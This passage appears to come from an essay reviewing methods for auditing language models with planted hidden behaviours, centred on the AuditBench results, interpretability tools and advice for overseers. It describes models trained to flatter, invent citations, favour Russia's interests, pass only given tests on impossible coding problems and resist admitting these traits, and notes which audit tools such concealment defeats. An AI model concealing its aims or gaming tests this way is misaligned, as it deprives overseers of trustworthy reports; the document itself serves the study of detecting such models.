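Newer summaries have done well on the model from the 2025 game. The J-lens list contained "reward" or "bias" even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a model without the hidden aim. AI investigators with access to a natural language autoencoder found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than those without, and could find it without the model's training data. But results on one model are a narrow basis for choosing a tool, and people can't play the game again once they know the hidden aim.

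*AuditBench* addresses both problems with 56 models and an AI investigator that can repeat the search. The models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Each behaviour has four models, which differ in how they learned it and how strongly they resist admitting it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target and gets at most one additional tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

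| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, helper model writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's side of the conversation, with helper | 53.2% |
| Target continues an answer that somebody else began, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
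| Altering activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. The five tools that do were useful mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained most effectively not to admit their behaviour, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles were among the better of these five tools. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group, but they made a difference in individual cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone and in 8 with a feature list, because the features drew its attention to the subject. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with the best prompting tools.

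A tool whose output reveals the evidence doesn't always help the investigator who uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and suggest three reasons for it. First, investigators often don't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper, the investigator never tried it. Second, a tool can distract them. When the researchers altered activations to promote honesty, targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, and investigators pursued these false leads. Third, investigators may not understand the evidence they see. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The feature list included the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions.

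Human reviewers also often failed to use information in an explanation. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a more capable investigator might close part of the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect.

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the success rates measure correct detections but not false alarms. An investigator that always included flattery among its ten guesses would be right for four of the 56 models without any evidence. The planted behaviours are also narrow additions to an existing model, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise gradually in ordinary training.

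### Open descriptions and questions about a suspicion

The distinction between general-purpose and targeted summaries fits these works fairly well, though this is an interpretation, since none of them uses it. A list of the strongest features is general-purpose, since it describes whatever is most active. The natural language autoencoder minimises the average squared error in reconstructing the activation, which is similar to the objective of the general-purpose rule. A question to an oracle about one suspected behaviour is targeted, and so is a count of how often "reward" appears in a J-lens list.

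In language models, as in the lending example, the part that explains most of the variance can be irrelevant to the question at hand. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for a concept into a part that the J-lens can express and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. But when they replaced one concept with another in that part alone, the new concept rose to the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they changed only the remainder. An overseer who wants to know what a model is ready to output can therefore ignore most of the variance, though she might need the remainder for other purposes, such as finding behaviour that has become automatic.

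Comparing two versions of a model comes closest to the original idea of a targeted summary. If the overseer was content with the earlier version, the differences in behaviour are exactly what she and the developer disagree about. Otherwise, the comparison omits part of what she objects to. She doesn't get the guarantee of Theorem 2 in either case, because it depends on projections and on her power to dictate their coefficients.

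The distinction may also help explain why activation oracles looked better in their first tests than in *AuditBench*. Karvonen and colleagues knew what kind of secret each model had and asked for it directly. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator didn't know what to look for, so they had the oracle describe activations from 50 generic prompts. Likewise, Gurnee and colleagues knew about the hidden aim when they counted "reward" and "bias". Someone without that knowledge might have overlooked the two words in a list dominated by ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

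An overseer with no suspicions should therefore start with open descriptions or varied prompts, as in the case of the Russian replies, and ask direct questions once she has something to ask about. Direct questions are risky because an oracle will usually answer even when it has no basis for an answer. If she asks whether a model favours one country and gets "yes" on 60 prompts out of 100, she should ask the oracle the same question about a model she trusts, using the same prompts. If she gets "yes" on 55 of them, she has learned very little about the model she suspects.
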